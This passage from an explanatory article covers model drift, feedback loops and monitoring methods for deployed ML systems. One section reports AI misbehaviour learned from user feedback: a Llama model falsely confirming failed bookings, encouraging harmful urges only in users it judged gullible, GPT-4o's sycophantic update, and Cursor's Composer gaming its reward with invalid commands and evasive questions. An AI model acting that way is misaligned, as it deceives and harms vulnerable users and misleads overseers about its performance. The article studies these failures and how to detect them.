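Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting close to zero. Like ordinary retraining, it ignores its own effect on the data. A further experiment kept the same loss formula but added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, this method often failed the test. Learners whose past predictions had made their data easier to predict had lower errors, so the method copied them.

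In a simulated news site, population-based training improved accuracy faster and also shifted readers' interests faster and further. The readership usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The simulation's rules guaranteed some shift, since every article a reader saw increased their interest in its topic, so the result shows only that the choice of training method can speed up the shift. A company that runs several versions of a recommender for months on separate groups of users and keeps the most accurate one may be applying similar selection by hand.

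Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. It worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Training on feedback from users who can be misled

Language models can influence their raters more directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

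In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges such as drug use. When the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and those users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else sensible advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions didn't state that these users were gullible.

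The attempted corrections were only partly successful:

- Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those data made up 75% of the training set, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.
- A second language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking.
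- Benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after training. With 2% susceptible users, they showed no difference from the original model at all.

Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiments don't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour. They do show that a model can learn it even when few users reward it, because a model that can recognise those users gets better feedback by treating them differently.

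### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known case of a misleading feedback signal involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update released over 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened in more detail than companies usually give.

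The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

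An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 2 points higher. With 20% of the weight on ratings, the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. Raising that weight to 30% leaves it ahead, by 0.7 to 0.6. A second increase of the same size, to 40%, makes the flattering answer win by 0.8 to 0.6.

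Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the update had been trained to improve.

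By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models before release. Earlier that week, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

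This was at most partly objective drift in the strict sense, because OpenAI changed the reward itself by adding a signal. But the company also noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A thumbs-up for a correct date measures something different from a thumbs-up for support in a family quarrel, so the same button may have come to reward agreement more often. OpenAI gives no figures for this and describes its explanation of the update as an early assessment. It hasn't published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

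### Assistants retrained every few hours

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The code editor Cursor trains on its users' reactions many times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how this works for Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept with probability p, the expected reward is

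0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when p is above 25%. Its training method needs data from the current version, so Cursor deploys an update and collects new reactions within two hours. This largely avoids relying on a reward fitted to older outputs.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users saw fewer distractions, which was the purpose, but the improvement would look much larger if judged by acceptance rate alone. The simplified reward would also give a higher reward to an obvious closing bracket with p = 0.9 than to a useful function with p = 0.4. Jain notes that the real reward takes the size of a suggestion into account.

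By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in user trials 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But two loopholes also emerged during training.

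The first came from missing data. Cursor discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so they never counted as failures. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid command has a reward of zero. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the model's own actions determined which of its failures were left out. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures.

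The second loophole was harder to spot because asking a question is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking instead of making a risky change. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with than a simulated test does, and that each one serves as a bug report. That is true of failures that annoy people or change an average, but not of the cases Williams and colleagues studied, in which the users who receive the worst answers give the best ratings.

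### Comparing the remedies

Using several signals reduces the error if their errors differ. If the goal and the error have equal variance, the goal accounts for 1/2 of the variance in one signal. Its share rises to 2/3 for the average of two signals with independent errors, and to 4/5 for four. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the share stays below 56% no matter how many signals are averaged. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies the idea to learned rewards. Reward models trained on the same ratings will probably share many errors, so a developer may gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as a test of whether code runs. A weighted sum of signals lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should prevent needless goodbyes.

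Developers can also limit how far training moves a model π from a reference model π_ref. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each answer y to a prompt x:

reward − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

The average of this logarithm is the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping. It could prevent the later decline but didn't improve the true score at a given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit on the average also does little to prevent rare, targeted behaviour. If a model has a divergence of 10 in 2% of conversations and stays the same in the rest, its average divergence is only 0.2. In continual training, if each version is the reference for the next, a small permitted change every five hours can add up to a large one within a month.

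Expert audits can find problems that no signal measures, as the testers of GPT-4o nearly did, but they can miss problems that affect few users. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations include none of those users, and auditors who do see the behaviour still have to recognise it. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help much, because in Williams and colleagues' experiments it almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Audits work better on conversations like those in the training data, including highly rated ones, than on standard test questions. Similarly, GitHub's engineers use new versions of its Copilot coding assistant in their daily work before the company tests them on customers.

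Delayed outcomes measure the goal better than immediate reactions do. A traveller may thank an assistant for a false confirmation, then discover the error on the day of the flight. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore measures both the acceptance rate and the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. For one new model, the acceptance rate rose by 12% and the number of characters kept rose by 20%. However, delayed outcomes take longer to collect, and many other things affect them. Han and colleagues found that whether users return is much harder to predict from a chatbot's answers than whether they leave a heart. Getting users to return is also an imperfect goal, since they may do so because they have become dependent.

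Training directly on delayed outcomes, such as next month's behaviour, also rewards a system for changing its users, which training only on immediate reactions does not. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long horizons improves, although their own attempts at this, with conversations of up to ten steps, were too unstable to show it. Using delayed outcomes to decide which model to release is therefore probably safer than training on them. Choosing between releases is still a form of selection, as the population-based experiments showed, but a few choices a year put far less pressure on users than millions of training examples.

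## Detecting changes in inputs, labels and accuracy

Cursor caught one of Composer's tricks because the share of responses with edits fell sharply, and OpenAI missed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly because none of its release tests measured it. What an organisation can measure depends on which data it has and when. A lender has the application at once and its model's prediction a moment later, but may wait years for the outcome. Methods that need only inputs therefore give the earliest warning, but only methods that need outcomes measure errors directly.

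### One feature at a time

The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, compares how the cases are spread over the categories or ranges of a feature. If p_i is the share of the training data in range i and q_i is the share of the recent data,

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i)

Suppose a lender trained its model when half of its applicants rented their homes and half owned them, and the split is now 60/40. The population stability index (PSI) is then 0.1 × ln 1.2 − 0.1 × ln 0.8, or about 0.04. Companies often set the alarm at 0.2, which this feature would reach at a split of about 72/28.

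PSI measures the size of a difference but doesn't account for how easily chance could produce it. With ten ranges and a large training file, an unchanged feature has an average PSI of about 9/n in a batch of n cases. That is 0.009 for 1,000 cases but 0.18 for 50, which is close to the alarm threshold of 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from a dataset on adults' incomes without changing anything. At that threshold, PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200. Empty ranges probably contributed, because they make PSI infinite unless the software replaces the zero with a small share.

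The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes sample size into account. It looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 30% of applicants in the training data earned less than €2,000 a month, 42% do now, and the gap is smaller at every other income. The test statistic is then 0.12. With n cases in each sample, a test at the 5% level gives an alarm if the statistic exceeds about

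1.36 × √(2/n)

In a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions counts as a shift if it exceeds 0.136 for samples of 200 cases each, or 0.061 for samples of 1,000. A gap of 0.1 could therefore be chance in the smaller samples but counts as a shift in the larger ones. For categories such as renting and owning, statisticians use a chi-squared test instead.

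### Several features at once

Tests on single features can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of a lender's applicants used to have low income and low debt, and the other half had high income and high debt. Now half have low income and high debt, and the other half have high income and low debt. Each feature is still split 50/50, so its PSI is zero, although the lender's risk has changed greatly.

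A kernel two-sample test compares whole cases. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, such as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two cases. The usual statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD² = (average similarity within the old data) + (average similarity within the new data) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

If we code low as 0 and high as 1, the squared distance between the two types of old applicant is 2, so the average similarity within the old data is (1 + e⁻²)/2 = 0.57. The average within the new data is the same. The squared distance between any old applicant and any new one is 1, which gives a similarity of 0.37. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 0.74 = 0.40, whereas two identical distributions would give zero. To check whether chance could explain the result, the software shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates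 the statistic each time.

Kernel tests lose power when the data have many dimensions, as images do. One alternative is to train a second model, a domain classifier, to distinguish old cases from new ones. If it does better than chance on cases it hasn't trained on, the distribution has changed. Another is to test the deployed model's outputs instead of its inputs, so each image is reduced to a few class probabilities.

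In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these options on two image datasets with ten classes each. They added noise, rotated or shifted images, removed examples of one class and made adversarial changes. The table lists some of the tests and the share of shifts each detected at the 5% level.

| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
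|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from the model | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method was also the most convenient, since a deployed classifier already produces the probabilities. The method can still miss a shift, because very different images can lead to the same ten probabilities.

### Shifts that do no harm

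Some of the shifts that Rabanser and his co-authors detected did not affect accuracy. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and evaluated it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate. They also found a harmless shift in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits whose training and test images supposedly come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set have a more open shape.

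How strange an altered image looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much it will harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small neural network on clean MNIST digits and fed it altered ones. Of the changes tested, only moving the digits within the image consistently did serious harm to performance, although to a person it looks milder than blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them. In a second experiment, on photographs with three levels of fog, only the densest fog consistently caused a significant loss of performance.

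Apart from the MNIST split, these are laboratory tests with artificial changes, so we can't use them to estimate how often real shifts are harmless. But they show that an input alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has dropped. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) makes the same point about methods that compare data distributions in general.

### Estimating label shift from predictions

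If an organisation knows how often its model makes each type of error, it can estimate how common an outcome has become without seeing any new outcomes. Suppose a hospital's model flags 80% of patients who have a disease (its true-positive rate) and 10% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). If π is the share of patients with the disease, the share that the model flags is

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

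If the model now flags 31% of patients, then the prevalence is π = (0.31 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 30%. The flagged share happens to be close to the prevalence here, but at a true prevalence of 5%, the model would flag 13.5%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this to any number of classes. It replaces the two error rates with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class, and replaces the division with a matrix inversion. The method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate, as long as the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the true-positive and false-positive rates differ.

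A poor model makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 patients, the flagged share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 − 0.1 raises this to 2.1 points. If the rates were 0.5 and 0.4, we would divide by 0.1, and the standard error would be about 15 points.

The method is valid only under pure label shift, in which patients with and without the disease each look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that mutations or partly effective vaccines can change a disease's symptoms. Suppose prevalence stays at 30% but milder symptoms lower the true-positive rate to 60%. The model then flags 25% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 21%. The hospital would conclude that the disease had become rarer, when its model was actually missing more cases.

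A maximum-likelihood method, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares with matrix inversion, uses the model's probabilities instead:

1. Start with the prevalence in the training data.
2. Use Bayes' rule to adjust each patient's probability to that prevalence.
3. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new prevalence, and repeat from step 2.

If the training prevalence was 10% and the model gives only two scores, one for flagged patients and one for the rest, the estimates in the example go from 16% to 22%, 25% and 28%, approaching 30%. With more detailed scores, this method can use information that a yes-or-no flag discards. But it treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so its estimates can be wrong if the model is overconfident.

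### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier's confidence gives a rough estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a model was 95% confident in 90% of its test cases and 70% confident in the rest, and was right that often in each group. Its test accuracy was 92.5%. If the less certain cases make up 40% of the new cases, the expected accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. This estimate is correct if the confidence levels still match how often the model is right, as they may under covariate shift.

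Other methods train an auxiliary model. In STUDD, a "student" model learns to imitate the deployed model on the training data. If the student makes more imitation errors on new data, this suggests that the inputs have changed.

Neither method can detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. In the earlier example, rising rents made weak applicants more likely to default, but their applications stayed the same. The lender's model therefore made the same predictions with the same confidence, and any estimate based on them also stayed the same.

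In general, no method can reliably estimate a model's accuracy from its inputs and outputs alone. A yes-or-no classifier that is right 95% of the time would be right only 5% of the time if every true answer were reversed and the inputs stayed the same. A method that sees only the inputs and the model's outputs must give the same estimate in both cases, so its estimate will be wrong by at least 45 percentage points in one of them. Every label-free method therefore depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same, and the unlabelled data can't fully confirm that assumption.

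Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the deployed model on those. In their experiments, this approximated the model's accuracy well with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels. The method works for changes that make inputs look different. For concept drift, a random sample is safer, because the errors may be in cases that look ordinary.

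### Two detectors that use errors

When labels arrive quickly, an organisation can monitor the errors themselves. Suppose a model sorts 100 customer emails a day, usually makes 10 errors, and staff correct them the same day. The company wants to know if the error rate rises to 14%. A cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), a method from industrial quality control, adds up the errors in excess of an allowance. The allowance here is 12, halfway between the two rates:

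S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + errors on day t − 12)

The maximum prevents a long run of good days from offsetting later errors. The detector raises an alarm when S is above 10. In the table, the error rate rises to 14% on day 4.

| Day | Errors | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 |
| 7 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 | 14 | 11 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming, since 4% of normal days have 16 or more errors. With these settings, detection takes about six days on average, and a false alarm occurs roughly once a year. Raising the threshold from 10 to 14 would cut the rate of false alarms to about a fifth and delay detection by about two days.

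The company has to choose the allowance in advance, which requires knowing the normal error rate and the size of the change it wants to catch. ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing") needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the error rates before and after many possible split points. If the older part has n₀ results, the newer part n₁, and the whole window n, the difference has to exceed

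√[ ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ]

A smaller δ means fewer false alarms. Suppose the window holds 2,000 emails, δ is 0.05, and the model made errors on 10% of the first 1,000 emails and 22% of the second 1,000.

| Split (older / newer) | Error rate, older | Error rate, newer | Difference | Required difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 1,500 | 10% | 18% | 8 points | 12.6 points |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 12 points | 10.9 points |
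| 1,500 / 500 | 14% | 22% | 8 points | 12.6 points |

The difference at the middle split exceeds the threshold, so ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older 1,000 results. The window then grows again until the next change. Engineers can also use the window's length to decide how much data to retrain on.

This flexibility makes ADWIN slower to detect changes. For the rise from 10% to 14%, the formula requires more than 4,000 emails after the change, or over 40 days. A tighter formula that uses the variance of the errors roughly halves this, but CUSUM with well-chosen settings is still much faster. However, CUSUM's settings have to be guessed if the normal rate is unknown or keeps changing.

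### Benchmarks of drift detectors

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews 15 methods of this kind, and two other recent benchmarks test many of them. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 detectors on seven real datasets. The researchers shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point. When they abruptly rearranged the input columns, ABCD(X), which monitors only inputs, ranked first on every dataset. When they changed the labels of one class and left the inputs alone, ABCD(X) had an average rank of 13.1 out of 14. SEED, which monitors errors, had an average rank of 2.7 in the first test and 1.1 in the second.

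Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most drifts but was prone to false alarms. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, reacted slowly but gave few false alarms, so its overall score was competitive. In Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark, it was among the worst. The two teams scored detectors differently, and Iovine and colleagues used default settings, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on the datasets other than the one they were testing it on. Both teams found gradual drift harder to detect than abrupt drift.

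A detector's results also depend on the model whose errors it monitors. On one artificial data stream, Iovine and colleagues scored three detectors by how rarely they gave false alarms and how quickly and reliably they found real changes. One, DDM, came first with one type of classifier and last with another, as its average interval between false alarms fell from about 238,000 cases to 1,400. A company that picks a detector from a published ranking should therefore test it on its own model's past errors.

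In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) question whether drift detectors are worth having. A detector compares two windows of data, so its result depends on where the windows begin and end. Suppose an average rises steadily from 0 to 10. Comparing the first half of the period with the second gives a difference of about 5, half the true change. In real data, nobody knows when drift occurred, so users can rarely verify an alarm. A model retrained after an alarm may improve because the data is newer, even if the alarm was false.

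In a comparison of drift detectors with simple retraining schedules on 11 data streams, random forests retrained at fixed intervals, without any detector, did very well. Two online forests, one with built-in drift detection, were about as good when they could learn after every case. When the online forests could update only as often as the scheduled ones, one of the scheduled forests was the most accurate on all 11 streams.

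This is good evidence for scheduled retraining but weaker evidence against detectors. Much of the difference came from the type of model, since forests beat the simpler classifiers with or without drift detection. With the same simple classifier, the best detector had a better median rank than periodic resets (9 against 12 for one classifier and 9 against 13 for the other). A detector can also be useful when retraining is expensive or someone has to investigate the cause. Both arguments depend on labels being available soon after the prediction, as do the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues. For a three-year loan, an error-based detector would start years late because it has to wait for the repayment outcome.

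### Checking continuously

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once on unchanged data. Running it again after every new label raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10%, recalculating it as each of 1,000 data sequences grew. The share of sequences with at least one error quickly exceeded 10%.

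Their own method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. It also ignores harmless shifts, because it tests only whether the model's risk, its average loss, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance:

1. Use a labelled test sample from before deployment to calculate an upper bound U on the model's original risk.
2. After each new label, or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound L on its current risk.
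3. Give an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If the risk hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever giving an alarm is at most δ, no matter how often the organisation checks. This guarantee requires a bounded loss, as when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. The organisation also needs true labels, but they can arrive late.

The guarantee makes the test cautious. Suppose a model had a 10% error rate on 1,000 test cases, U is 12.5%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The test then gives an alarm only when L exceeds 17.5%. A rise in the true error rate from 10% to 16% exceeds the tolerance, but the test will probably never detect it. A larger test sample before deployment would bring U closer to 10% and let the test detect smaller increases. The detection delay also depends on the size of the increase. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence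 sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

The basic test tracks the average risk since deployment, which can hide recent damage if the data keep drifting. For example, if a model has an error rate of 10% for a year and then 30%, the average takes another four months to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution: start a new test at every time step and give an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen. The average interval between them is at least 1/δ steps, so with one new test a day and δ = 0.001, it is at least 1,000 days.

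### Too many alarms

A lender that tests 200 independent, unchanged features every day at the 5% level gets 10 false alarms a day on average. If a harmful shift happens once a year, staff will get about 3,650 false alarms for each real shift, and they will soon stop reading the alarms. Correlation between features doesn't change the average, but it causes false alarms to cluster, which makes them look more like a real event.

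The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature gets a level of 0.025%. The lender then has a false alarm on about 5% of days, or 18 days a year. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the gap must now be about 0.095 instead of 0.061 for a KS test to detect a shift. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that, even with this correction, separate tests detected shifts about as well as kernel tests.

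Singh reports that KS tests raise far fewer false alarms than PSI on small batches, on at most 0.4 days in 30 on average. But even a single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, and this dataset had 14 features. The software had probably already corrected or combined the results, so the figure is weak evidence about uncorrected tests.

Very large samples cause a different problem, because the tests detect real but trivial changes. Suppose the share of renters rises from 50% to 50.3% between two samples of a million applicants. With no real change, a difference this large would occur about once in 50,000 comparisons, so a significance test raises an alarm even after the Bonferroni correction, although the PSI is only about 0.00004. A lender can avoid both problems by raising an alarm only when a difference is both statistically significant and large enough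 to matter.

A small shift in a feature that the model relies on heavily can do more damage than a large shift in one it barely uses. After an input alarm, it is therefore often better to label a random sample of recent cases than to retrain at once.

### Monitoring language models

The inputs of a language model are text, so there are no ready-made features to compare. A company can monitor simple properties such as the length, language and topic of the questions. It can also convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and apply a kernel test or domain classifier to the embeddings. Iovine and colleagues note that drift detection for images and other complex data usually relies on such representations. The company has to keep using the same embedding model, because a new version would change all the numbers and the test would detect a shift even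 if users asked the same questions.

A company may struggle to tell whether its users or its language model changed, particularly if another company runs and updates the model. It can check by running a fixed set of questions every day, since any lasting change in those answers must come from the model, its instructions or the grading. But with 200 questions and a success rate of 85%, each day's result has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points if the model's answers vary at random, so the company would miss small changes unless it combined several days' results.

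Accuracy is also harder to measure because an open question has many good answers. Companies often use a second language model as a grader, and that grader can change too. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, and the grader approves 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The approval rate is then 0.95 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 82%. Now suppose a new version of the grader still approves 95% of good answers but approves 60% of bad ones, while the share of good answers falls to 70%. The approval rate rises to 0.95 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 84.5%, even though the chatbot has become worse.

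To catch this, the company can keep a set of answers that people have judged and run every new version of the grader on them. This measures the new error rates, and the formula for label shift then gives the right result: (0.845 − 0.6)/(0.95 − 0.6) = 70%. The correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors on current answers as on the stored ones. That assumption can fail because a new chatbot may write in a different style, which is also why a reward model fitted to old answers can misjudge new ones.

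Fresh human judgements avoid that assumption. Suppose the grader scores 10,000 recent answers and people judge a random 400 of them. The company takes the grader's average over all 10,000 and adds the average difference between the two scores (human minus grader) on the 400. This method is called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is correct on average however bad the grader is, but a bad grader adds little information. In the example, the standard error is 2.2 points with the new grader and 1.8 points with the old one, compared with 2.3 points for the 400 human judgements alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the idea to continuous monitoring with a limit on false alarms. The method still treats the human judgements as the truth, so if people's standards change, or if they prefer answers that flatter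 them, the corrected estimate will reflect their mistakes.

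## Detecting changes that the model itself causes

The monitors in the previous section compare new data with old data, or predictions with outcomes. Both comparisons can mislead when the deployed model influences the data. A harmful model can look accurate because it brings about the outcomes it predicts, while a useful one can look wrong because it prevents them. Fybish and Susnjak call these self-fulfilling and self-negating loops. An organisation needs some evidence of what would happen without the model in order to recognise either loop.

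### Why monitors are silent at a stable point

In the two-group lending example, the stable model predicted that 75% of risky applicants would default, and 75% did. If the model had given everyone the same score, and therefore the same interest rate, only 70% of risky applicants would have defaulted. A calibration check finds no problem because the predicted and actual rates match. A drift test comparing this month with last month also finds no problem, because retraining returned the same model and the distribution stayed the same.

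Only a comparison with data from before deployment could reveal the extra five points. The lender loses that comparison if it replaces its reference data at every refit. Even if it keeps the old data, it can't tell whether the model or a recession caused the increase.

Monitors also raise no alert for the lender that stopped lending to a creditworthy group after ten loans, because the borrowers it still approves repay as predicted.

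### Harmful predictions that come true

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates a self-fulfilling prediction with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patient dies without it, and the next model is trained on records that show even lower survival among transplant patients.

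Such a change can improve a model's test results. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor (a tie counts as half). Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients die, which gives an AUC of 0.62. If the hospital stops treating the high-risk patients and 70 of them die, the AUC rises to 0.75.

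*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death. An invented example with 1,000 patients shows how this affects a monitor. The model predicts death for 70 of the 100 patients who would die anyway and for 180 of the 900 who would survive.

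| | Without the model's influence | If clinicians act on every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Share of deaths that the model predicted | 70% | 89% |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 28% | 100% |
| Correct predictions | 79% | 97% |

Every accuracy measure improves while 180 more patients die. A hospital would notice that deaths had almost tripled. But if clinicians acted on only a tenth of the false alarms, mortality would rise from 10% to 11.8%, which could also happen if sicker patients were arriving.

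In one experiment, Adam and his co-authors started with a false-positive rate of 20% and reset the alarm threshold after each update to keep the rate at 20%. On test data with unaltered outcomes, the false-positive rate kept rising while the AUC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but many former false alarms now counted as correct, so the threshold was set too low.

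The usual advice to retrain regularly also failed when there was feedback. A model updated every year did much better without feedback than one trained once on data from 1996 and 1997, but the older model did better with feedback. Retraining only on the latest year was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it after the hospital changed its record system. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations are a worst case, and the damage grew more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less.

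The researchers also explain that standard drift detectors have limited use here because the drift matches the model's predictions. They propose testing whether the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted has risen since deployment, as it does from 70% to 89% in the table. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, the test needed 440 new patients when the initial false-positive rate was 5%, and 20 when it was 20%. The test is simple, but it compares the present with the time before deployment, so it can't separate the model's influence from other changes since then. For example, it can raise an alarm if new patients are easier to classify.

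### Successful treatment that looks like an error

Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts a 30% risk of complications for a group of patients if they are not treated. The hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, and the treatment halves the risk. Only 15% of the group then have complications, so the monitor shows the model predicting twice as many complications as occur. If the hospital retrains on the latest year's records, the new model predicts 15% for similar patients, and the hospital does not treat them.

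| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Complications per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| 4 | 15% | No | 300 |

Retraining on all past records doesn't solve the problem. The predicted risk then hovers around 20%, and patients get the treatment in only about two years out of three.

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model appears to deteriorate. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response and recommend including the treatment in it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* similarly points out that the original predictions described patients without the treatment that the model later triggered.

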